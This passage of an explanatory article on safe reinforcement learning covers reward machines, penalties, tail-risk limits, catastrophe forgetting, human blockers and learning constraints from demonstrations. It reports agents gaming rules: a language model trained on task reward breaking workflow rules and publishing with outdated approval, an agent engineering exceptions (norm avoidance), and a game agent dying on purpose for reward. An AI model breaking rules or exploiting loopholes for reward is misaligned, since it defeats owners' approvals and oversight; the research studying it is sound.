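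To train the robot with an ordinary algorithm, the designer pairs every state of the environment with every state of the machine. A warehouse with 500 positions and a two-state machine gives 1,000 combined states, and the reward is Markov over these combined states. The robot has to keep tracking the machine's state after training because its policy depends on that state.

The machine relies on a labelling function, which *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes as determining which events are taking place at each moment. If this function misses the supervisor's withdrawal message, the machine stays in its permitted state and gives no penalty for trips made before the next withdrawal.

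Toro Icarte and Klassen note that reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions. A machine with finitely many states cannot keep an unlimited count, so it could check that the robot returns every trolley it borrows only if the number on loan has an upper limit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares what 17 ways of specifying objectives, including Markov rewards and LTL, can express. It warns that many methods for learning rewards from people assume a Markov objective. Such a method could not learn the permission rule from examples that do not record the permission.

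### What translation into rewards can guarantee

Alur and colleagues asked whether a designer can translate a rule into a reward without knowing the environment's probabilities. For the translation to work, every policy that maximizes expected reward must also maximize the chance of keeping the rule over an endless run, whatever those probabilities are. They proved that no discounted reward machine can do this in general, even for rules as simple as "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter an unsafe state". The proof also covers rewards that depend on the full history.

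The difficulty is discounting. Suppose the robot must never roll into the stairwell, and at the start of a run it chooses one of two brakes. Brake A has a 1% chance of failing immediately and otherwise never fails. Brake B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at every step, so it is certain to fail eventually. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty w for the failure, the expected discounted penalties are

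Brake A: 0.01 × w

Brake B: 0.00001 × w / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001 × w

The robot chooses brake B, which fails after 28 hours on average at one step per second, although brake A has a 99% chance of never failing. Raising the weight w doesn't change this choice, because w multiplies both penalties.

A discount factor of 0.99999 would reverse the choice, since brake B's expected penalty would rise to about 0.5w. But a brake with a failure risk of 1 in 100 million per step would bring the problem back, and for any discount factor below 1, some risk is small enough to cause it. The theorem therefore rules out a single translation that works in every environment, but it does not prevent a designer who knows the relevant probabilities from choosing a suitable discount factor.

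Alur and colleagues also proved that averaging the reward over time solves the problem for these simple rules. The reward machine gives 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Over an endless run, the expected average reward per step equals the probability of never violating the rule, which is 0.99 for brake A and 0 for brake B.

Average reward also has limits. For example, a rule may require a robot to keep returning for inspection forever, which LTL writes as G F inspected. A robot that returns at very long intervals complies fully, but its inspections barely affect an average over all steps. Alur and colleagues proved that when the agent maximises average reward, no reward machine that depends only on event labels, and not on the particular environment, can translate this rule correctly for every environment. They left open whether a machine built for a specific set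 of states and actions could.

### What learning from samples can guarantee

Even with the right objective, an agent has to learn from experience how its environment behaves. Yang and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability. They required the number of samples to grow at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and with the accuracy and confidence the designer asks for. They proved that an algorithm can give this guarantee in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Stay out of the aisle for 100 steps" is finitary, but "always stay out" and "eventually deliver" are not. Alur and colleagues separately proved that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for safety rules in general.

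Imagine a robot facing two unlabelled switches. One sometimes locks the stairwell door for good, and the other sometimes opens it and lets the robot roll in. Each switch works with probability p per press and otherwise does nothing. Until the robot has seen a switch work, it can only guess which is safe. To keep the chance of a wrong choice at or below δ, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 5%, that is about 2,300 presses if p is 1 in 1,000, and 2.3 million if p is 1 in a million. Since the robot does not know p, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also tested existing LTL algorithms and found that the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

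A designer can avoid this result by limiting the rule to a single eight-hour shift, which at one step per second is 28,800 steps and therefore finitary. Guarantees are also possible if the designer knows the smallest probability in the environment. The designer already knows which action breaks the permission rule, because the robot can enter the aisle only by driving in. Checking the current permission before each move can therefore enforce the rule without learning from samples. Learning is harder to avoid when a violation depends on unknown consequences, as with the switches.

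### Duties that arise only after a breach

Some rules apply only once the agent has broken another rule. For example, if the robot enters the aisle without permission, it should stop and alert the supervisor. Philosophers and logicians call such a rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to order more next.

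An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying a single linear temporal logic (LTL) formula has no reason to perform a duty that arises only after it breaks another rule. Suppose the formula combines "never enter without permission" with "if you do, report it". Entering without permission makes the first part false, so the whole formula is false whether or not the agent reports the entry.

A reward machine can encode the duty to report a breach with a third state, which the robot enters when it breaks the rule and leaves when it reports. The designer could subtract 1 for every second the robot spends in that state. A bonus for reporting would be riskier, because it could make breaking the rule worthwhile. If the shortcut gains the robot 4, the penalty for a forbidden entry is 20 and the bonus for reporting it is 25, the robot ends up 9 ahead, so it would break the rule to collect the bonus.

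A well-trained robot seldom breaks the rule, so ordinary testing may never show what it does after breaking it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a test in which the researchers forced their agent to make the wrong move and then verified whether the secondary obligation held from the resulting state.

### Ranking violations ahead of reward

Researchers who study norms, the rules and conventions an agent should follow, often keep them separate from the task reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates an agent's mission from its norms on the grounds that designing one reward to balance obligations and permissions is "full of pitfalls".

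In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) argues that designers should treat compliance with a norm as an obligation, not as a preference to trade against task performance. Pinocchio stands for the learning agent, which will do anything for reward, and Jiminy Cricket stands for the adviser that tells it which rules apply. Alcaraz criticises AJAR, an earlier framework from the same research, for turning ethical judgements into numbers and combining them with the task reward.

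The proposed design builds on work by Neufeld and learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. The agent first discards actions whose expected violations exceed a threshold, then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If every action exceeds the threshold, it keeps those with the fewest expected violations. Suppose the forbidden shortcut has an expected reward of 14 and one violation, the long route has a reward of 10 and no violations, and parking has neither. The agent takes the long route. It would do the same if the shortcut's reward rose to 14,000, whereas with any fixed penalty, a large enough reward would make the agent take the shortcut.

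This ranking conflicts with the continuity axiom. A fast trip without a violation is better than a slow trip without one, which is better than a fast trip with a violation. If avoiding violations always comes first, no gamble between the two fast trips is exactly as good as the slow one, because any chance of a violation makes the gamble worse than the slow trip. No single reward can therefore fully represent the agent's goal, although a large enough penalty can produce the same behaviour in a particular warehouse.

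The thesis also handles exceptions, using software advisers that represent people with an interest in the agent's behaviour, such as its user and its manufacturer. The advisers put forward arguments that can defeat one another. In the warehouse, the argument that the supervisor has reissued permission might defeat the prohibition on entering. Another argument, that the new permission covers only small parcels, might then defeat the first and restore the prohibition for a robot carrying a large parcel.

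The ranking still depends on accurate estimates of future violations, and the designer still has to pick a threshold, a choice that Alcaraz calls arbitrary in Neufeld's version. With a threshold of zero, an estimation error of 0.001 violations could rule out a harmless action, while a looser threshold would allow some real violations.

The other weakness is what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent manipulates the conditions that determine whether a norm applies. If robots with a low battery may use the aisle without permission, a robot could drain its battery on purpose. This would not count as a violation, so putting avoiding violations ahead of earning reward would not prevent it. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce the problem as a first step.

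### Training a language model where breaking the rules pays

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested a much simpler remedy, a fixed penalty that depends on the history of the run. The agents were language models completing office-style workflows with software tools. Their instructions included the rules, but the tools still let them break those rules.

Shen calls a task a reward–context conflict if a compliant run can complete it but some rule-breaking run earns more reward than every compliant one. For each task, the software ran a compliant solution and a rule-breaking one, and confirmed that the rule-breaking solution earned more than an upper limit on what any compliant run could earn.

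The penalty subtracts λ from the reward of any run that contains a violation, even if the agent later puts things right. Let V_s be the highest reward with a violation and V_c the highest without one. The best policy complies exactly when

λ > V_s − V_c

In one release workflow, the best compliant reward was 0.87, and a rule-breaking run earned 0.91. Because the checker always catches the violation, the break-even penalty is the difference, 0.04, without dividing by a small probability. Shen set λ to 1 throughout, far above 0.04.

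In the main experiments, Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. In one task, the model completed computing jobs either locally or through requests to an outside service, with a limit on the number of requests. Shen counted a violation as profitable if the run earned more than any compliant run could. The table gives results on 24 task instances, with two attempts at each, and reports work as a fraction of the total available.

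| Result | Before training | After training on task reward | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| All recorded violations | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Task completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on task reward made the model more productive but less compliant. The reward measured real work accurately, so a faulty measure of the task did not cause this failure. The penalty removed profitable violations, but 4 of the 48 runs still broke a rule without gaining by it. The penalised model also made more requests to the outside service when the limit was higher, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

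Rule-breaking spread even when most training tasks gave no incentive for it. Shen trained one model on a mixture of tasks, 25% of them conflicts, and another on conflicts alone. After the same amount of training, profitable violations on the computing task reached 18.8% for the first model and 81.3% for the second. With further training, the first model reached 97.9% after 128 updates. By then its work under the higher limit was perfect, so a test of permitted work alone would have missed the problem.

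Adding the penalty late was less effective. Shen took a model that had already learned to break the rules and trained it further, with and without the penalty. On the computing task, it broke a rule in 44 of 48 runs after training with task reward alone and in 34 after training with the penalty.

### Transfer to changing approvals

Shen then tested the models on workflows they had not been trained on. In one kind, the agent had to publish a finished product with a current test report and approval, and the owner changed the requirements partway through. In one run, the owner issued a new validation rule and replaced the approval conditions. The model trained only on task reward published with the old approval, while the penalised model renewed its report and obtained a new approval before publishing.

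| Workflow | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and approval requirements change | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, with permission withdrawn and reissued | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| An approval itself creates new requirements | not reported | 27.1% | 62.5% |

The figures are the share of runs that completed the task without a violation. The second row is closest to the warehouse rule and shows the weakest transfer. In that test, the owner revoked permission to use an outside vendor and later granted a new permission with a different scope. The penalised model still broke a rule in 28 of 64 runs, and 17 of those violations were profitable. A designer could not rely on this training alone to keep a robot out of a closed aisle.

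Results also varied by industry. When Shen rewrote the changing-evidence workflow for four industries, the penalised model completed 88% of runs safely in warehouse operations but 46% in public services. The underlying rules were identical, so much of the difference probably comes from how the model read the descriptions and used the renamed tools.

### Why the simple penalty worked

The experiment is consistent with the theorems about Markov rewards, because the checker examined the whole run before applying the penalty. The language model also had access to the instructions and earlier messages as it worked, so it had the information that the penalty depended on. The tasks were finite, a compliant solution always existed, and the penalty was well above the measured gap in reward. Under those conditions, the penalty produced a large improvement without a separate cost signal or a rule that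 put avoiding violations ahead of reward.

The checker is the hardest requirement to meet elsewhere. Shen built each environment so that software recorded every relevant action and could decide whether it broke a rule. An automated attempt to design new workflows produced 7 usable ones from 24 requests. In an ordinary office, a manager might write that an outside service is "probably fine for the public data", and no program could reliably decide what that permits.

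The agent also loses the same 1 point for one violation as for ten, so after the first violation it gains nothing by obeying the rules for the rest of the run. This matters little if first violations are rare, but a warehouse robot that has entered the aisle once without permission should still have a reason not to do it again. Penalizing each violation would restore the incentive to obey, provided that the penalty exceeds what the agent gains from each further violation.

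Shen did not test how readily larger models learn violations, but notes that stronger models may handle such simple rules better from the start. The 0% rate also comes from only 48 runs, and a true rate of a few per cent could easily produce the same result.

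## Violations that are too rare to learn from

Shen's 48 test runs were too few to rule out a violation rate of a few per cent. The warehouse shortcut causes a collision on only 0.1% of trips, and the worst harms are usually even rarer.

Rarity causes three separate problems. The agent may never encounter the harm in training, so it cannot learn from a penalty or cost signal. When the harm does occur, an average over many runs can hide it. And an agent that has learned to avoid a harm stops producing examples of it, so further training can make the agent forget what it learned. Improving a robot's memory of collisions addresses only the third problem, and only if the robot has already had a collision.

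### How many trips it takes to see a rare harm

If each trip has an independent collision probability p, the chance of completing n trips without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision per trip, the chance of completing 1,000 trips without one is 37%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trips without a collision, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a run that long at most 5% of the time. In general, showing that the rate is below p takes roughly 3/p collision-free trips.

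| Collision rate per trip | Chance of no collision in 1,000 trips | Clean trips needed for 95% confidence | Time at 200 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 3 million | 41 years |

A harm that is 100 times rarer and 100 times worse than another adds the same amount to expected harm, but takes 100 times as many trips to detect. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that deploying the car does more good than harm. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident.

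A penalty that makes a violation unprofitable on average may still fail to discourage it during training, because most batches of experience contain no violations. Suppose a shortcut earns 4 points more per trip than the alternative but causes a collision once in 1,000 trips on average. With a penalty weight of 5,000, the shortcut loses 1 point per trip on average. If the algorithm updates the policy after every 100 shortcut trips, about 90% of batches contain no collision, and in them the shortcut is ahead by 4 points per trip. In a batch with one collision, it is behind by 46 points per trip. Many algorithms limit how far one batch can move the policy, so a rare bad batch may not offset the good ones. Raising the weight to 50,000 has no effect on the batches without a collision.

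Some algorithms also cap the penalty for a catastrophe. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained one agent with a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. This version clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could not exceed the reward available over a whole run.

### When the cost model has never met the harm

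Raising the Lagrange multiplier does not help if the estimated costs leave out the harm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the agent takes a single action and the cost budget is zero. The paper's method trains agents mostly inside a learned simulator that predicts reward and cost, but sets the multiplier β from costs measured in real runs.

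| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost | Score used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − β × 0 = 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − β × 0 = 1 |

The simulator predicts no cost for the unsafe action because its training data contained no example of the harm. The agent therefore chooses the unsafe action, the real run exceeds its cost budget, and the multiplier β rises. But β multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the two scores stay at 0 and 1. β grows without limit while the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

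Ramirez and colleagues suggested treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that the constraint may be impossible to meet. In this example the safe action meets the constraint, so a designer should also check whether the predicted cost differs between safe and unsafe actions. The example assumes that the simulator is not trained on the violations that raise β. A working system would normally add them to the simulator's data, but one collision among thousands of collision-free trips may barely change a model trained to minimise average error.

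Shmueli and Shperberg also compared predicted and real costs in 18 training runs. The simulator underestimated cost in 17 of them, by about a third on both a StarCraft battle and a simulated running robot. Underestimating every cost by the same proportion would not change the agent's choices, because the method rescales the cost estimates before weighing them against reward, but rescaling cannot restore a cost that the simulator predicts as zero.

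### What an average hides

Expected cost is the sum of each harm's cost multiplied by its probability. If a bruise has a cost of 1 and a fatal crash a cost of 10,000, one bruise per shift and one fatal crash per 10,000 shifts have the same expected cost, so a budget that allows one also allows the other. The designer can prevent this by giving fatal crashes their own cost signal and budget, but must then estimate a very small probability.

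Two other kinds of limit depend on how harm is spread across runs. One is the limit on the probability of harm from the first section, known as a chance constraint. If D is the total cost of a run, c a threshold and α the highest acceptable probability, it requires

P(D > c) ≤ α

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 10% of runs. The table compares three policies whose average cost is 10 per shift. The second policy comes from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), which uses a budget of 25.

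| Cost per shift | Average | Chance of exceeding 25 | CVaR of worst 10% | CVaR of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every shift | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 in 10% of shifts, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 in 1% of shifts, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |

A 5% chance constraint would accept the policy with the most destructive shifts, because it counts how often a shift exceeds 25 and ignores by how much. The CVaR of the worst 10% does not separate the last two policies either. If fewer than 10% of runs cause harm, this CVaR is always ten times the average harm, so limiting it is the same as setting a lower limit on the average. If collisions occur on 1 trip in 1,000, the designer would have to look at less than the worst 0.1% of trips to learn anything more, which is fewer than ten trips out of 10,000.

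Jiang and colleagues use the name CVaR for a different quantity, the average amount by which runs exceed the limit, counting runs within the limit as zero. With a limit of 25, this average is 7.5 for the second policy and 9.75 for the third. A designer needs to check which definition each published CVaR limit uses before comparing them.

### Training on the worst cases

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost on three simulated navigation tasks. In the worst 10% of runs, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget across all runs, so the usual reporting of average cost would have exposed them. CPO was an exception on one task, where its average cost of 19 was within the budget but its average over the worst 10% of runs was 139.

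They then tried four stricter approaches on a navigation task with many hazards. One raised the multiplier based on the worst recent runs, and another predicted the whole distribution of future costs for each action. As the penalties grew, the agents earned almost no reward, but CVaR stayed above about 130. On simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought CVaR within the budget while keeping a high return.

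Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the worst cases only if the policy often produces runs that are both safe and high-scoring. For one policy on a navigation task, at most 7% of runs were both. This explanation is tentative. At least one method controlled the worst cases on each walking or running task, but none did on any navigation task, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

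The worst cases are hard to estimate because the worst 1% of 100 runs is a single run. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, fits a curve to results beyond a threshold and extrapolates to more extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used it to train policies for hedging (trading to offset financial risk). These policies behaved much like ones trained on the observed CVaR in normal markets, but lost less in extreme ones. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the theory to safety costs and replays extreme cases more often. This significantly reduced violations during training.

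*SteinGate* (2026) warns that direct estimates of the worst cases can be so unstable that training swings between excessive caution and catastrophic failure. It instead compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with a reference distribution that the designer has labeled safe.

Extrapolation suits harms that vary in degree, such as financial losses or speeding. If the warehouse cost signal records only whether a collision occurred, the method has nothing to extrapolate from. The designer could log the robot's closest distance to a person on each trip, but would have to assume that near misses and collisions follow the same pattern.

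### Learning from a reward that arrives at the end

A joint chance constraint requires a whole run to stay safe with at least a given probability. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a controller may deliberately fail as often as the constraint allows. In the paper's smallest example, doing nothing has zero cost but counts as a failure, while an attempt has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the lowest-cost policy makes an attempt in only half of its runs. Always trying would raise the success rate to 50%, and each successful run would still have a cost of 1.

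The same thing happened with a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps at least 60% of the time while keeping its total speed low. Under the usual formulation, the robot stayed near the start on some runs and took long, careful routes on the others. Schmid and colleagues changed the objective to count only the cost of successful runs. On a map with a narrow gap, the average cost of a successful run fell from 16.2 to 14.3.

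With the new objective, most failures came from risky manoeuvres near obstacles. The constraint treats a robot that stays at the start as just as unsafe as one that hits an obstacle. In the warehouse, a parked robot only causes a delay, so the usual formulation could be less harmful there.

Schmid and colleagues obtained these results with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a run and needs a model of how the robot moves. Reinforcement learning was harder because the robot receives the reward for meeting the constraint only at the last step, and only if it has reached the target safely. A new policy that never reaches the target safely never receives this reward, so there is no indication of which of its 15 moves to change.

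They therefore trained in three stages. The robot first practised from random starting points with a large final reward, so that some runs began near the target. It then practised from its real starting point. Finally, the algorithm adjusted the reward until the success rate was close to 60%. Training took 91 to 132 minutes, while dynamic programming took under two minutes for each reward setting. The learned policy did not use the narrow gap, and its successful runs had an average cost of 16.3. Schmid and colleagues suspect that the algorithm settled on the longer route because it started from a very cautious policy. Dynamic programming becomes impractical when the state has many variables, so it may not be an option for a real robot.

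### Forgetting a catastrophe

An agent can also return to a harmful action after learning to avoid it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a game in which a player earns more reward the higher they stand on a hill, but dies by stepping over the edge at the top. A DQN agent quickly learned to turn back before the edge. With further training, it began to walk uphill regardless of its position, and fell again.

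DQN learns from a buffer that typically holds only the agent's most recent steps. Once the agent stops falling, new experience pushes the old falls out of the buffer, and the agent can learn only that higher is better from the data that remain. A larger penalty does not help, because no example of the penalty remains. If the warehouse robot's buffer holds 10,000 trips, then 10,000 trips on the long route will remove every shortcut collision from it.

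Lipton and colleagues added a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It learns from a permanent store of states that preceded catastrophes, mixed with an equal number of safe states. The algorithm subtracts λF when it updates the value of an action. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Simply replaying catastrophic states more often was no better than ordinary DQN.

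The designer has to choose how many steps ahead the fear model predicts. In a pole-balancing task, five steps of warning sometimes left the agent too little time to recover, so Lipton and colleagues used 20. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the agent's score, but the agent died about as often as it did without the model.

They also proved that if the best policy enters danger states with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the hill task's λ of 40, the bound would be 0.4, too loose to be reassuring.

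Saunders and colleagues found further evidence of forgetting. In Pong, they forbade the agent from entering the area near the bottom of the screen and set a penalty larger than any score it could earn, but the agent never stopped entering the area. To find out why, they measured how often a trained agent tried to enter it under different settings.

| Choice of action | Attempts per episode while learning continued | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
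|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent attempted forbidden actions most often when it always took its most likely action and kept learning, so randomness alone does not explain the attempts. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

Switching learning off before deployment prevents this type of forgetting, but the robot then cannot adapt to changes. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained simulated robots to obey speed limits while they repeatedly lost and regained limbs. With CPO, violations rose sharply when the robots' bodies changed. Robots trained with Safe EWC, which discourages changes to network parameters that mattered earlier, kept to the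 limits but lost some performance. Existing methods generally failed to both stay safe and retain earlier skills.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee by calculating a region of parameter values in which the policy provably keeps its earlier safe behaviour, and restricting later training to that region. The method so far requires a finite set of states and actions, and the region may be so small that it limits new learning. In the paper's tests, policies trained with ordinary EWC could still lose their safe behaviour.

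### Having a person block catastrophes

An agent that learns only from penalties has to cause harm before it can learn to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training and replace any catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked attempt. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training.

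The agents had no catastrophes in Pong or in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting their own defensive barriers. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden area by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering it. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed because the agent could score more by dying on the first level and replaying it than by going on to the second. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could move along the top of the screen to a corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not recognise this unusual position as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its training data, and the retrained Blocker cut deaths to a twentieth of the earlier rate.

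They estimated the labour as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the agent trying to enter the forbidden area took about 4.4 hours, at 166 observations per example and 0.8 seconds per observation. Once the agent had learned to avoid the area, it made only one attempt per 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. In the warehouse, where one trip in 1,000 yields an example, collecting 120 would take 120,000 trips, or 600 days at 200 trips a day. An agent that deliberately sought out dangerous situations under supervision would supply examples faster.

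Blocking also requires enough time to react and an action that can still prevent the harm. To reduce the labour, *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned agent to decide when to interrupt a robot, what correction to make and when to hand back control, while a person can still take over. The learned agent could still miss an unfamiliar danger, as the Road Runner Blocker did.

### Searching for rare failures

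A tester can look for the situations most likely to cause failures instead of waiting for failures to occur. Uesato and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. The trained humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to show which starting positions were dangerous. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen more often, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict risky starting positions. They then tested the final agent on the positions the network rated most dangerous.

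| Task | Typical episodes to find a failure, random testing | With the search | Typical speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |

A search that favours dangerous situations overstates the failure rate, so the tester has to correct for how often each situation normally occurs. Suppose someone steps out from behind a shelf on 1 shortcut trip in 500, and the robot hits them half the time. If no other situation causes collisions, the collision rate is 1 in 1,000 trips. A tester who knows the 1 in 500 figure could stage 100 encounters, observe about 50 collisions and divide the 50% rate by 500. Random testing would need about 100,000 trips to estimate the rate as precisely.

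With a correction of this kind, Uesato and colleagues estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The version chosen by the search was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the newest version was not necessarily the safest.

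The search relies on the final agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If training has removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the network may rate the dangerous situations as safe. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the work of random testing alone.

A failure in a simulator gives engineers a specific case to investigate and may show that one policy is less reliable than another. But a simulated failure rate applies to the real warehouse only if the simulator gets the frequency of events, the physics and the human behaviour right. Saunders and colleagues point out that it is hard to simulate how people would change their behaviour in response to an AI system. If the simulated workers never run or carry ladders, a test without failures provides no evidence about how the policy would behave around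 workers who do.

Designers can also make rare situations more common during training. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold. In the warehouse, staging an encounter on every shortcut trip would raise the collision risk to 50% and lower the break-even penalty from 4,000 to 8. The robot would quickly learn to avoid the shortcut, even if the owner's collision budget allowed occasional use. To keep the intended trade-off, the designer would have to count each staged collision as 1/500 of a collision. Calculating that figure would require observations from the real aisle.

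## Learning the safety rule from people

The repairs so far require the designer to write down what counts as harm. A collision is easy to define, but the warehouse owner may also want the robot not to crowd people. Workers can recognise crowding without being able to say at what distance and speed it begins. A program can try to learn such a rule from people instead. It can work backwards from demonstrations to a reward, infer a constraint from what careful demonstrators avoid, or fit a reward model to people's comparisons of different runs.

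### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Suppose an experienced worker drives the robot by remote control for a few days. The program guesses a reward function, computes how a robot that maximises it would behave, and compares that with what the worker did. It then adjusts the guess and repeats the process until the two behaviours match.

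People do not maximise anything perfectly, so many methods assume that a demonstrator chooses a run τ with probability proportional to exp(β × r(τ)). Here r(τ) is the return of the run, and β expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks runs with a high return. Suppose β is 1, the worker takes the long route on all 50 trips, and the program already knows the gain and the collision risk of the shortcut. The only unknown is the penalty weight w, and the chance that the worker takes the long route on a given trip is

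1 / (1 + exp(4 − 0.001 × w))

| Penalty weight w | Chance of the long route on one trip | Chance of the long route on all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 73% | About 1 in 6 million |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 million | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

The demonstrations make a low penalty implausible, but the robot cannot tell from them whether the penalty should be 20,000 or 1 million. If an urgent parcel raises the gain from the shortcut to 30, the break-even penalty rises to 30,000, and a robot that learned a penalty of 20,000 will drive through the aisle.

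The demonstrations also don't show why the worker avoided the aisle. A careful driver has no collisions, so the same 50 trips would fit a reward that penalises the aisle's rough floor as well as one that penalises collisions. A robot that learned the rough-floor reward would use the aisle once somebody resurfaced it, and would have no reason to avoid people standing on the long route. The lava in *Inverse Reward Design* posed the same problem, because no behaviour in training could touch it. If the method assumes a perfect demonstrator, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every policy is then equally good. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers usually deal with this ambiguity by adding terms that favour some reward functions over others, or by assuming in advance which ones are likely. Both methods select a single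 reward without adding any evidence about accidents.

### Inferring a constraint from what demonstrators avoid

Designers can often write the task half of the reward easily, since "deliver quickly" is a simple formula. Anwar and colleagues keep that half fixed and learn only what is forbidden. In their example, an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is shorter, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert takes the upper bridge even though it yields less reward, which suggests that something rules out the lower bridge but does not show what.

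The inference finds the prohibition that makes the demonstrator's choices most probable. Suppose the warehouse has a third route past the loading dock that scores 3 less than the long route, while the shortcut scores 4 more. With β = 1 and nothing forbidden, the worker would take the long route only 1.8% of the time. Forbidding the shortcut raises that to 95%, so the prohibition explains the worker's behaviour very well. Forbidding the dock as well raises it to 100%, even though the worker may have avoided the dock only because it is slow. A program that maximised only the fit would forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term that favours fewer prohibitions.

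Their method uses a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a score near 1 if it is permitted and near 0 if it is forbidden. An agent learns to maximise the known reward within the current prohibitions, using the Lagrangian method. The algorithm then raises the network's scores for steps the expert took and lowers them for steps the agent took, so steps that only the agent takes gradually become forbidden. The cycle repeats, with the agent training again under the new prohibitions.

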